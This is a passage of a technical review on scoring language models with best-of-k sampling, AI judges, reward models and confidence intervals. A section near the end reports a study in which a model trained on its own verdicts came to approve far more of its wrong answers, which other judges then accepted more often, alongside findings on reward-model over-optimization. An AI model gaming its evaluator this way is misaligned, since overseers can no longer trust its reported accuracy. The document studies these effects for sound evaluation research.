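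Di and colleagues prove that the guarantee for Best-of-Majority does not get worse as the number of samples grows, and that no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. They also tested the method on AIME24 with Qwen3-4B, a 7-billion-parameter reward model and 100 to 2,000 samples per question. Selection by score alone tended to get worse with more samples. Best-of-Majority stayed roughly level and beat both alternatives from 200 samples on, but AIME24 has only 30 questions, so a difference of one question changes the score by 3.3 points.

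This reliability means losing rare correct answers, which are the ones that raise pass@k at large k. In most of the AIME24 tests the threshold was 0.5%, so with 2,000 samples a correct answer had to appear at least ten times to be kept, while pass@2,000 would count it if it appeared once.

### What a better checker could still find

A low selected score can result from a weak model, a weak selector, or both. Iyengar separates the two factors by writing the chance of success as the chance that the samples include a correct answer, multiplied by the chance that the selector picks a correct answer when there is one. The first factor is pass@k. If it is close to zero, no selector can help much. If it is high and the second factor is low, a better selector would raise accuracy without changing the model.

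The best reason to keep reporting pass@k is that selectors do improve. On MATH-500, a score that combines many weak checkers picked the correct answer for 86% to 93% of questions, while AI judges choosing from the same candidates reached about 81%. The improvement did not carry over to GPQA's science questions, where the combined score reached only about 43% and a single AI judgement did better. High coverage therefore shows how much a better selector could gain, but it doesn't show that anyone can build such a selector.

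Coverage may also indicate where methods other than selection can work. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write practice problems related to one hard programming problem, with tests and reference solutions. They then trained the model on these practice problems without checking any of its answers to the original problem. On LiveCodeBench problems that the model had solved at least once but in fewer than 70% of 512 samples, this raised average accuracy by 35 percentage points. The gains disappeared on problems where the model had almost never produced a correct answer. A rare success therefore suggested that the model could learn to solve the problem more often, even though nobody had identified which answer was correct.

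With an exact checker, selected accuracy equals pass@k, because setting f = 0 in the formula for selected accuracy gives 1 − (1 − a)^k. Software that checks formal proofs comes closest to this, provided that the formal statement matches the original problem. If such a checker rejects some valid proofs, the system only needs more samples. For example, if half of the correct proofs pass, each sample succeeds with probability a/2 instead of a.

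Tests for code are often exact on some problems and poor on others. Iyengar ran 80,403 stored programs for CodeContests problems and found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems but accepted many on a few. Averaging f over a benchmark can hide the problems with poor tests.

An imperfect checker can still be good enough when k is small. If correct answers always pass and a fraction f of wrong answers also pass, selected accuracy falls short of pass@k by at most k times f. With f = 0.001, the shortfall is at most one percentage point at k = 10. At k = 1,024, the same guarantee requires that no more than about one wrong answer in 100,000 passes.

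## Whether an AI judge picks the better answers

Essays, medical advice and answers to research questions usually have no answer key or tests, so researchers often ask a language model to score them. In a best-of-k study, the same judge may both choose one of the k samples and give the score that is plotted for it. The resulting curve rises with k even if the judge chooses badly.

### Why a judge's own scores exaggerate the gain

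A winning answer has a high score partly because it is good and partly because the judge happened to overrate it. To see how much overrating can contribute, suppose the true quality of a question's samples follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. If score and quality have a correlation of r, the scores have a standard deviation of 1/r.

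Let M_k be the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest of k scores then averages M_k/r. True quality makes up only a fraction r² of the scores' variance, so an answer that scores s has an expected quality of r²·s. The average gain over a single sample is therefore

M_k / r by the judge's scores, and r · M_k in true quality.

The gain measured by the judge's scores is 1/r² times the true gain. For r = 0.5 and k = 16, M_k is about 1.77, so a perfect selector would gain 1.77 standard deviations of quality. The true gain from the judge's selections is half of that, 0.88, while the gain measured by its scores is 3.53, twice what a perfect selector could achieve.

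Both figures rise with k, so researchers can't tell from the shape of the curve that the scores overstate the gain. In this model, multiplying the scores by r² corrects the size of the gain on average, but researchers need reference labels to estimate r. Rescaling also can't improve the selection if it keeps the scores in the same order, because the same answer still ranks first.

To correct this, Shah and Li evaluated the winner with a score that had not been used to select it. A fresh score from the same judge removes the noise that changes from one call to the next, but not the errors the judge makes every time, such as overrating long answers. In the example, the noise has a variance of 3. Suppose 2 of this comes from consistent errors and 1 from variation between calls. The table shows the gain that different scores would give for the same selected answers.

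| score used to measure the gain | average gain at k = 16 |
|---|---|
| the score that selected the answer | 3.53 |
| a fresh score from the same judge | 2.65 |
| a different judge that shares half of the consistent error | 1.77 |
| a judge with unrelated errors, or accurate human labels | 0.88 |

Only the last row gives the true gain. A second judge therefore helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first judge's.

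### Agreement across questions and within them

Researchers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference labels over all the answers in a test set. That correlation can look good even if the judge has little ability to choose the better of several answers to the same question. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) compared the two on 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each question had four answers, three from Llama-3.3-70B and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. The judge, GPT-5, scored every answer from 0 to 100.

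Landesberg's main measure is the share of the possible gain that the judge recovers:

(quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice),

with each quality averaged over questions. A judge no better than chance recovers 0%, and a perfect one recovers 100%. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system has to pick at random and gets 0.74 on average, which is a recovery of zero.

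GPT-5's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but the judge recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

The within-question correlation is the correlation between scores and labels after subtracting each question's average from both. It was only 0.27. The rest of the agreement was about which questions had better answers overall, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to one question.

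Differences between questions accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between question averages, r_b, and the within-question correlation, r_w:

r = √(0.74 × 0.81) · r_b + √(0.26 × 0.19) · r_w ≈ 0.77 r_b + 0.22 r_w.

With r_w = 0.27, the last term contributes only 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. If the judge had ranked each question's answers at random but agreed equally well on the average for each question, the overall correlation would still have been 0.41.

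Ties made the selection even weaker. The judge gave the same score to both answers in two thirds of the pairs, and on nearly every question at least two answers shared the top score. Landesberg attributes this to coarse scoring, since the judge used only about 20 values between 0 and 100. But in Landesberg's simulation, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, so the bigger problem seems to be that the judge gave the same score to many answers of different quality.

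Results varied widely between judges. Landesberg tested five others on 500 of the questions.

| judge | overall correlation | within-question correlation | possible gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The 21% figure therefore applies to one judge, and newer models may do much better. But for all five judges, the overall correlation was higher than the correlation within questions.

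A judge's measured performance also depends on which answers it compares. Landesberg had a fifth answer to each question, from a model told to be unhelpful. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the other four. A benchmark that pairs good answers with obviously bad ones can therefore overstate how well a judge chooses among good answers.

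The candidates in the main test came from different models and system prompts, whereas a best-of-k curve samples one model repeatedly. Landesberg ran a pilot closer to best-of-k, with four samples from Llama-3.3-70B per question, GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 supplying the reference labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot had only 24 questions, so this figure is very uncertain. The reference labels in the main test, which Landesberg took unchanged from an earlier dataset, are also only stand-ins for quality. But doubtful labels cannot fully explain the low recovery, because it was still only 30% on 512 mathematics questions whose answers were simply right or wrong.

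### Comparing answers in pairs

One way to reduce ties is to show the judge two answers and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs and compared the results with separate scores for the same answers. The share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of the pairs, the separate scores had tied although the reference labels differed. Direct comparison nearly always produced a preference in these pairs, and 78.5% of those preferences were correct, so the judge could evidently detect differences that its scores did not record.

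The main test covers only choosing the better of two answers, and 500 of its 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the recovery figures higher. When Landesberg compared all six possible pairs among four answers, recovery was lower with pairwise judging than with separate scores, falling from 26.2% to 12.3% with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 questions and from 79.8% to 68.6% with GPT-5 on 40. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% with separate scores is so far above the 21.0% in the main test that the two tests must differ in more than size.

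Choosing among several answers is harder than judging one pair, because the best answer has to beat every rival. If a judge had an 80% chance of preferring it to each of five rivals, and the comparisons were independent, it would beat all five only 33% of the time. Real comparisons are not independent, so the drop should be smaller. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of AI research agents were less accurate when they had to pick a verified answer from a group with four to seven flawed alternatives than when they judged it against one alternative at a time.

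Averaging several scores for each answer can also break ties. Landesberg averaged five scores per answer on 500 questions, which reduced the share of questions with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the judge's errors did not come from random variation between calls.

### When a larger pool makes the choice worse

In the normal model above, the true gain always grows with k. Outside that model, the gain can shrink as k grows if the answers a judge overrates most are among those it scores highest, like the tidy wrong proofs in the counting example. Researchers use the term over-optimization for cases where selecting more strongly for a score eventually lowers the quality the score is meant to measure.

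In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As a small model chose from more answers, its score for the chosen answer kept rising, while the large model's score for that answer rose at first and then fell.

To compare selection with training, they measured how far each moved the answers from those of the original model. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become. For best-of-k, it is

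log k − (k − 1)/k.

The formula follows from the rank of the winning answer. Each possible answer has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score below it. A random sample is equally likely to have any rank. The highest of k samples has a rank below u with probability u^k, so its rank has density k·u^(k−1). Selection therefore makes an answer of rank u k·u^(k−1) times as probable. The logarithm of this ratio is log k + (k − 1) log u. For the winner, log u averages −1/k, so the logarithm of the ratio averages log k − (k − 1)/k.

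The distance is 0.64 at k = 4, 1.84 at k = 16, 3.62 at k = 100 and 5.93 at k = 1,024. It depends only on k unless there are ties, which make it smaller. Gao and his co-authors found that the large model's score under best-of-k closely followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of this distance and α and β depend on the reward model. The score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines.

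Rare answers with very high scores matter more as k grows, as Di and colleagues' results showed, so a test at small k gives little information about accuracy at large k. *The geometry of AI validation* (Fitas, 2026) gives an example using programs from an 8-billion-parameter model. Knowing the selected answer's average accuracy at every k from 1 to 8 narrowed its possible accuracy at k = 100 only to between 19% and 99%, and the true figure was 72%. The extremes are mathematical possibilities rather than likely outcomes. The selector was a set of generated unit tests rather than an AI judge, but the argument applies to any score.

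Average accuracy can also rise while selection gets worse on some questions. For the same model's programs, Fitas found that going from one sample to 100 raised average accuracy from 54% to 72%, but accuracy fell by more than one percentage point on 10 of the 164 tasks, and the largest drop was 72 points.

Evidence on recent AI judges is mixed. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of over-optimization up to k = 40. Two small models answered 200 medical and 200 scientific questions. GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B selected one of the k answers to each question, and a separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded it. The selected answers scored higher than a single sample in all 32 combinations of model, judge, subject and k. The average gain grew from 7.8 points on a 100-point scale at k = 4 to 17.2 at k = 40.

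The separate grader makes this much better evidence than a curve drawn from the judge's own scores, but the judge and the grader read the same list of criteria for each question. Any flaw in that list would affect both models' scores in the same way, and someone asking a new question would rarely have such a list. The result shows that a judge given good criteria can pick answers that meet those criteria better when it has more samples to choose from. It is weaker evidence about judges that have to decide for themselves what a good answer contains.

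*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a much worse outcome for judges without an answer key or such criteria. Most of its experiments trained a model on a judge's verdicts, but it reports the same problem when a judge only selected among samples of code and competition mathematics.

### The same judge on two different models

Iyengar's results showed that tests and reward models may pass one model's wrong answers more often than another's, and AI judges can do the same. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers without an answer key, and found that errors from stronger models were harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones tended to make an early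 mistake and then reason consistently from it.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar pattern in difficult mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all better at spotting errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than errors by the other two. These studies compare different models, so they do not show that training a given model has the same effect.

In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) tested a Qwen2.5 model on 500 GSM8K questions before and after training. An answer counted as a success only if it was correct and appeared in a box, as the instructions required. A small trained verifier, not an AI judge, selected the answers. It scored each answer for correctness and for format, then chose the one with the highest sum. The researchers also used this sum to build the training data for DPO, which makes the higher-scoring answer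 in each pair more probable and the lower-scoring one less probable.

| | base model | trained model |
|---|---|---|
| answers in a box | 42% | 98% |
| success of a single sample | 30.2% | 64.7% |
| questions with at least one success in 16 samples | 87.2% | 93.3% |
| success of the selected answer out of 16 | 73.4% | 67.3% |
| possible gain recovered by the selector | 76% | 9% |

Training improved the model's single answers and its coverage, but the selected answer got worse. With 64 samples, the gap widened, with the base model at 76.2% and the trained model at 64.5%.

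The format score explains this result. Most of the base model's failures were answers without a box, which the verifier recognised almost perfectly. About 72% of the base model's boxed answers were correct (30.2% divided by 42%), close to the selector's success rate of 73.4%, so simply avoiding unboxed answers helped a great deal. After training, almost every answer had a box, so the format score no longer separated successes from failures. The selector had to rely on its correctness score, which was much less accurate, and its choices were hardly better than random.

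Cieślak and Łubiński express this with a formula for the probability that the format score ranks a random success above a random failure. If q is the share of failures that already have the right format, this probability is

(1 − q) · A_format + q · A_other,

where A_format is the probability when the failure lacks a box, and A_other is the probability when it has one. For the base model, q was 0.16 and the result is 0.84 × 0.997 + 0.16 × 0.507 = 0.92. For the trained model, q was 0.96 and the result is 0.04 × 0.995 + 0.96 × 0.489 = 0.51. The verifier could still recognise a missing box as well as before, but hardly any boxes were missing.

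The ranking of the two models therefore depended on the selector. When the researchers selected by the correctness score alone, the trained model's success rate stayed at 67.0%, while the base model's fell to 57.6% because many of its correct answers had no box. The same could happen with an AI judge that is good at noticing poor structure but bad at noticing false claims. Training that fixed the structure of every answer would improve the model but leave the judge with only the differences it judges badly. Cieślak and Łubiński did not test this, and a stronger correctness score might have kept the trained model ahead.

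Training against a judge can also make the remaining errors harder for other judges to detect. In Zhou's main experiment, a Qwen3-4B model answered GSM8K questions, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on those verdicts. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The table shows how often several judges accepted the model's wrong answers before and after this training.

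| judge | before training | after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |

Requiring approval from the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges together did not solve the problem, since all three still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. Adding a second judge from another company therefore does not guarantee that the two judges' errors will be unrelated.

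The size of this effect depends on the set-up. Zhou made the model answer without written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When the model could reason first, it was right about 84% of the time, and the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 points. A judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so the maximum overstatement shrinks as the model becomes more accurate.

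Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 71.9% to 1.2% when the judge wrote down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. This works for questions with one short answer that the judge can usually find itself. It helps little with essays, because two good essays may have almost nothing in common.

### What a study should report

The judge that selects the answers should not also score them for the curve. Human labels are the safest replacement for its scores. A second judge is cheaper, but the study should compare its scores with human labels on a random sample of the selected answers. A sample of all answers is less useful because errors that both judges make are more common among the selected ones.

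A report that gives an overall correlation should also give within-question agreement, the share of tied pairs, the share of questions with a tie for first place, and the rule for breaking ties. The figures should be measured on the kind of candidates the judge will score in use, which are repeated samples from one model, with no deliberately bad answers added.

A study should also measure the share of the possible gain that the judge recovers, rather than infer it from a correlation. Landesberg estimates that a judge needs a within-question correlation of about 0.17 to recover a quarter of the gain from four answers, 0.42 to recover half and 0.76 to recover three quarters. These thresholds are rough, since GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.27 but recovered only 21%. Measuring recovery directly requires reference labels for every candidate answer to a question, but only for some of the questions.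 With labels for about 500 of the 5,000 questions, Landesberg estimated GPT-5's recovery at 23.2% (interval 17.3% to 29.1%), close to the 21.0% from the full set. The study should measure recovery at the largest k on the curve, because a judge that selects well from four answers may not select well from a hundred.

A study comparing two models should repeat these checks on fresh samples from both and report the quality of a random sample, the selected answer and the best available answer for each model. If the trained model's random and best answers are better than the other model's but its selected answer is worse, as on GSM8K, the selector is the likely cause.

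## Confidence intervals across questions at one sample count

Each point on a best-of-k curve is an average over a limited number of questions and samples per question. Repeating the study would give a slightly different average, so the point needs a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. Its width depends on whether a repeat would draw only new samples for the same questions or new questions as well. The intervals below are valid for a single k chosen in advance, and claims about many values of k at once need wider ones.

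### The same questions or new ones

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52 right. Both always give the same answers, so B is certainly better on these questions. But if the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the score of a model that can answer half of the pool will typically differ from 50 by about 5. B's two-question lead is then weak evidence that it is better on the pool.

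For a fixed list, the unknowns are the model's success probabilities on the m listed questions, while for a population, the unknown is the distribution these probabilities come from. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) also makes this distinction.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) argues for treating an eval's questions as a random sample from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions, because researchers usually want to measure a skill rather than performance on those particular questions. This applies to the dispute about RLVR, since neither side cares about the 30 questions on AIME24 for their own sake.

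The fixed list of questions is the right target when those particular questions matter. Wang's examples are a driving test with published questions and a set of famous open problems. The fixed list is also the right target for predicting whether another laboratory would get the same score by rerunning the same benchmark.

Few benchmarks are random samples, which is a further argument for the fixed list. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe random sampling of tasks as a modelling assumption and point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The assumption can also make intervals too wide. If a benchmark's designers always use the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, a new edition would vary less than a random sample. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*,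 repeatedly drew sets of questions with a fixed mix from MATH-500, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time.

A general claim about what training does to a model needs the population interval, even though the sampling assumption holds only approximately. A study can report both intervals, since they use the same data.

### The interval for one model

The recipe for a population interval is short. For the chosen k, calculate each question's estimate from its n samples, using the formula for pass@k or the one for selected best-of-k. Take the standard deviation s of these m estimates. The standard error of their average is s/√m, and the 95% interval is

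average ± 1.96 · s/√m.

With m = 100 and s = 0.40, the standard error is 0.04 and the interval is ±7.8 percentage points.

The standard deviation across questions already includes both differences in difficulty and the variation each question's estimate would show with a new set of samples. Jain and colleagues calculated their error bars this way and described them as showing variation across questions rather than across repeated answers, but the error bars include some of both.

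The two parts add up as variances:

variance of the average = (between-question variance + within-question variance) / m.

If the list of questions is fixed, between-question variance doesn't contribute to the standard error, because a rerun would use the same questions. The table gives the standard error under each view, assuming a between-question standard deviation of 0.35 and a within-question standard deviation of 0.20.

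| | fixed list | population |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions | 0.0200 | 0.0403 |
| 100 questions, within-question SD halved | 0.0100 | 0.0364 |
| 200 questions | 0.0141 | 0.0285 |

Halving the within-question standard deviation takes about four times as many samples per question at k = 1. This halves the standard error for the fixed list of questions but reduces it only a little for the population, where doubling the number of questions reduces it much more.

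### Why more samples are not more questions

The 400 graded answers in a study with 20 questions and 20 samples per question are not 400 independent observations of the population, because if one sample fails on a hard question, the others probably will too. Milletarì and Kundu simulated such a study, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Treating all 400 answers as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, while grouping them by question gave 0.073, almost three times as large. Taking more samples per question keeps shrinking the first standard error towards zero, even though the study still covers only 20 questions.

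Miller calculates the benefit of extra samples at k = 1 when the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-question variance is 1/12, and the average sampling variance of a single answer is 1/6. Drawing two samples per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and drawing four cuts it by half. Unlimited samples would cut it by two thirds, the same reduction as tripling the number of questions with one sample each.

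Lowering the temperature does not solve this problem. In Miller's example, setting it to zero removes the sampling variance, but the probabilities that were spread between 0 and 1 become exactly 0 or 1, which raises the between-question variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is then as large as it was with one sample at the original temperature, and more samples per question can no longer reduce it.

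### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, their scores are usually correlated, since both tend to do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. Treating the scores as independent therefore overstates the standard error of their difference. For example, if each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.40 across 100 questions, assuming independence gives a standard error of √(0.04² + 0.04²) = 0.057 and a 95% margin of ±11.1 points.

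A paired comparison uses this by subtracting one model's estimate from the other's on each question and applying the recipe to the m differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, the margin is ±3.9 points. A lead of 6 points is then clear evidence of a difference, though it would be inconclusive under the calculation for independent scores.

The gain from pairing depends on how similar the two models are. The variance of the difference is

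Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B),

and a standard deviation of 0.20 here implies a correlation of 0.875 between the two sets of estimates. This may be realistic for a base model and a lightly trained version of it, but two unrelated models would agree less.

Pairing removes much of the between-question variance, so sampling noise makes up a larger share of the remaining variance and extra samples become more useful. Wang estimates the smallest difference in average accuracy between two typical models that would be statistically significant at the 5% level on HumanEval's 164 problems.

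| type of comparison | smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| independent scores, one sample per question | 11 points |
| independent scores, many samples averaged | 8 points |
| paired, one sample per question | 8 points |
| paired, many samples averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, Wang found that sampling noise was usually the larger part of the error in a paired comparison. These results are for average accuracy. The share of error from sampling noise could be different at large k, where a few hard questions account for most of the difference between two models.

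Even paired comparisons need many questions to detect small effects. In an example where the differences have a standard deviation of 1/3, Miller calculates that a study needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. With the 30 questions of one AIME year, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 17 points.

Published tables sometimes mix the two kinds of standard error without labeling them. Milletarì and Kundu compare Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on business tasks for AI agents. On 104 banking tasks, the average success rate rose from 0.479 (standard error 0.030) to 0.624 (0.034), a gain of 0.145 (0.012). The first two standard errors include the variation between tasks. The third is about what sampling noise alone would produce with 20 attempts per task, so it applies to a rerun on the same tasks.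 It is too small for a new set of banking tasks, because the gain varied a lot from task to task, with 69 improving and 28 getting worse.

For the whole population of tasks, the reported 95% intervals for the difference include zero at both k = 5 and k = 20. This fits the sharpening view, but it does not show that the two models are equal, because an interval that includes zero could also include a gain or a loss large enough to matter.

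### Resampling questions

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating the calculation on resampled data. For a population interval, the researcher draws m questions at random from the m in the benchmark, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn question keeps all its samples. The researcher averages the estimates for the drawn questions, repeats the drawing and averaging thousands of times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the averages. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses this method for its success rates, keeping all 20 outcomes of every task drawn.

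The bootstrap should resample questions but not the answers within each question. Each question's estimate already contains sampling noise, so resampling the answers would count that noise twice. It would also distort pass@k when k is close to n. For example, if a question has one success in n samples and k = n, its estimate is 1. About 37% of resamples would leave out that success, and the estimate would drop to 0. Rarely solved questions would therefore pull the resampled scores below the original score.

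Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, because the formula s/√m gives nearly the same result. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities whose standard error has no simple formula, such as the share of a training gain that Zhang and colleagues recovered by replacing some of the base model's tokens. The training gain, which is the denominator of that share, is also an estimate, and the bootstrap accounts for this by recalculating the whole ratio for each resample.

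The combined models' 6.1-point lead over the trained model at k = 256, with an interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points, is a good example of a paired interval for a best-of-k gain. The interval comes from resampling the 120 AIME questions 10,000 times, separately within two groups of 60, and scoring both systems on the same resampled questions each time. Treating the two scores as independent could have given a margin of up to about ±12 points, too wide to distinguish the gain from noise.

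Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Keystone*, apply the same standard to selected answers, here images chosen by an automatic scorer. They call an improvement over best-of-N significant only if a 95% paired bootstrap interval over prompts lies entirely above zero. They chose all settings on separate prompts, so no setting was picked because it happened to do well on the test prompts.

These intervals don't account for differences between training runs. If a study trains one model, its interval describes that model, and a second run of the same training method might give a different curve.

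### When questions are related

The recipe assumes the questions are independent draws from the population. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one text or including variations of one problem. A model that misunderstands the text may get all the questions about it wrong. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out the same problem in benchmarks for AI agents, where tasks that share an application involve the same menus and steps.

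Miller's solution is a clustered standard error, which treats each group of related questions as the unit. Miller subtracts the overall average from each question's estimate, adds up the results within each group, and squares each group's sum. Dividing the square root of the total of these squares by m gives the standard error. If the questions in a group tend to be right or wrong together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. For a paired comparison, the same calculation uses the differences between the two models. The table shows Miller's results for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, in percentage points.

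| benchmark | what the questions share | ordinary standard error | clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | a text passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | a text passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | one problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

Some newer benchmarks include the correction from the start. *ATLAS* (2026), which tests how models handle long documents, uses clustered standard errors for the parts in which several questions share a context.

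Clustered standard errors work well only when there are many groups. Qiu tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates and fills them with different names and numbers. A small Qwen model answered sets of 100 problems drawn from 10 to 100 templates. The bootstrap in the last column resampled whole templates.

| templates × problems from each | standard deviation of pass@1 (points) | ordinary 95% interval contained the true score | bootstrap interval contained the true score |
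|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

With only ten templates, the ordinary interval missed the true score about half the time. The bootstrap interval contained it much more often, but still less than 95% of the time, because ten templates give little information about how much templates differ.

Earlier results can help determine how much to widen the interval. If ρ is the correlation between problems from the same template and each template contributes V problems, the ordinary interval should be wider by a factor of √(1 + (V − 1)ρ). A pilot on other questions gave ρ = 0.74, so the factor for ten problems per template is 2.77. After this correction, the intervals for pass@1 contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. For pass@16, the figure was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten.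 The correlation was much harder to estimate at k = 16, where estimates from different pilots ranged from 0 to 0.61. A correction that works for single answers may therefore fail for a best-of-k curve.

Some groupings of questions don't need clustered standard errors. When Qiu treated the subjects and difficulty levels of MATH-500 as clusters, the formula predicted the extra variation fairly well. But that variation arose only because the mix of subjects and levels changed from one draw to the next, and it disappeared when the mix was fixed.

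### How many samples to draw

The number of samples n affects only the within-question part of the error. For pass@k, that part has an exact formula, which Milletarì and Kundu derive. The estimate for a question averages over all groups of k samples, and most of these groups overlap. Two groups that share r samples contain 2k − r different samples between them, so both fail completely with probability (1 − p)^(2k−r). If they had no samples in common, this probability would be (1 − p)^(2k). The variance is the average of the difference over all possible overlaps:

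variance = Σ w_r · [(1 − p)^(2k−r) − (1 − p)^(2k)], summed over r from 1 to k,

where w_r = C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k) is the chance that two randomly chosen groups share exactly r samples. Drawing more samples makes large overlaps rarer, which lowers the variance.

In the earlier example with n = 10, k = 5 and p = 0.2, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.29. With only five samples, the estimate would be a single yes or no, with a standard deviation of 0.47. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler approximation of the variance, k²(1 − p)^(2k−2) · p(1 − p)/n, which makes the standard deviation 0.26 in this example. The approximation is good when n is much larger than k, but it can be far too low when they are close.

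For a fixed list, the standard error is the square root of the sum of these variances, divided by m. The true p is unknown, so researchers substitute c/n. This makes the estimated variance zero for any question with no successes or no failures, even though p may not be 0 or 1.

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by assuming the worst possible p for every question, and concludes that n should be at least two to four times k. The table extends this calculation to other values of n, for large k, and gives 95% margins in percentage points.

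| samples per question | largest SD for one question | margin with 500 questions | margin with 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = k | 0.50 | ±4.4 | ±17.9 |
| n = 2k | 0.32 | ±2.8 | ±11.6 |
| n = 4k | 0.22 | ±1.9 | ±7.9 |
| n = 8k | 0.15 | ±1.4 | ±5.5 |

These margins cover sampling noise only, so a population interval would be wider. In practice, margins for a fixed list are smaller than the worst case, because a model solves many questions either easily or almost never. Still, with 30 questions, even n = 4k may not be enough to separate methods with similar scores. Three of the methods that Fang and colleagues compare on AIME 2024 score between 29.6% and 32.3% at k = 32, and this 2.7-point spread is well inside the worst-case margin of ±7.9 points.

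Yue and colleagues set n equal to the largest k, which makes the right end of each curve its noisiest point. Suppose that five of the 30 AIME24 questions have an even chance of being solved in 1,024 attempts and that the outcome is practically certain for the other 25. Sampling noise alone then gives a margin of ±7.3 points, or about two questions. Determining whether such noise could explain the crossovers requires a paired test.

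For a population interval, more samples are worth drawing until the within-question variance is small compared with the between-question variance. In the worst case, n = 4k reduces the within-question variance to about 0.05, while the between-question variance is 0.12 in the example with a standard deviation of 0.35. Beyond that point, extra computation is better used on new questions, if any are available.

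### Few questions, and scores near 0 or 1

The factor 1.96 assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for small benchmarks and extreme scores. Suppose n = k and a model solves 29 of 30 questions. The usual interval runs from 90.2% to 103.1%, although a score cannot exceed 100%. If the model solves all 30, every estimate is 1, the standard deviation is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point.

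The bootstrap does not help here, because resampling 30 successes always gives 30 successes. When Taşaltı and colleagues compared pass@k with CoT-pass@k, the difference for one model was exactly zero on all four benchmarks, so the bootstrap interval ran from 0 to 0. They warn that this reflects a limit of the method, not certainty that the true difference is zero.

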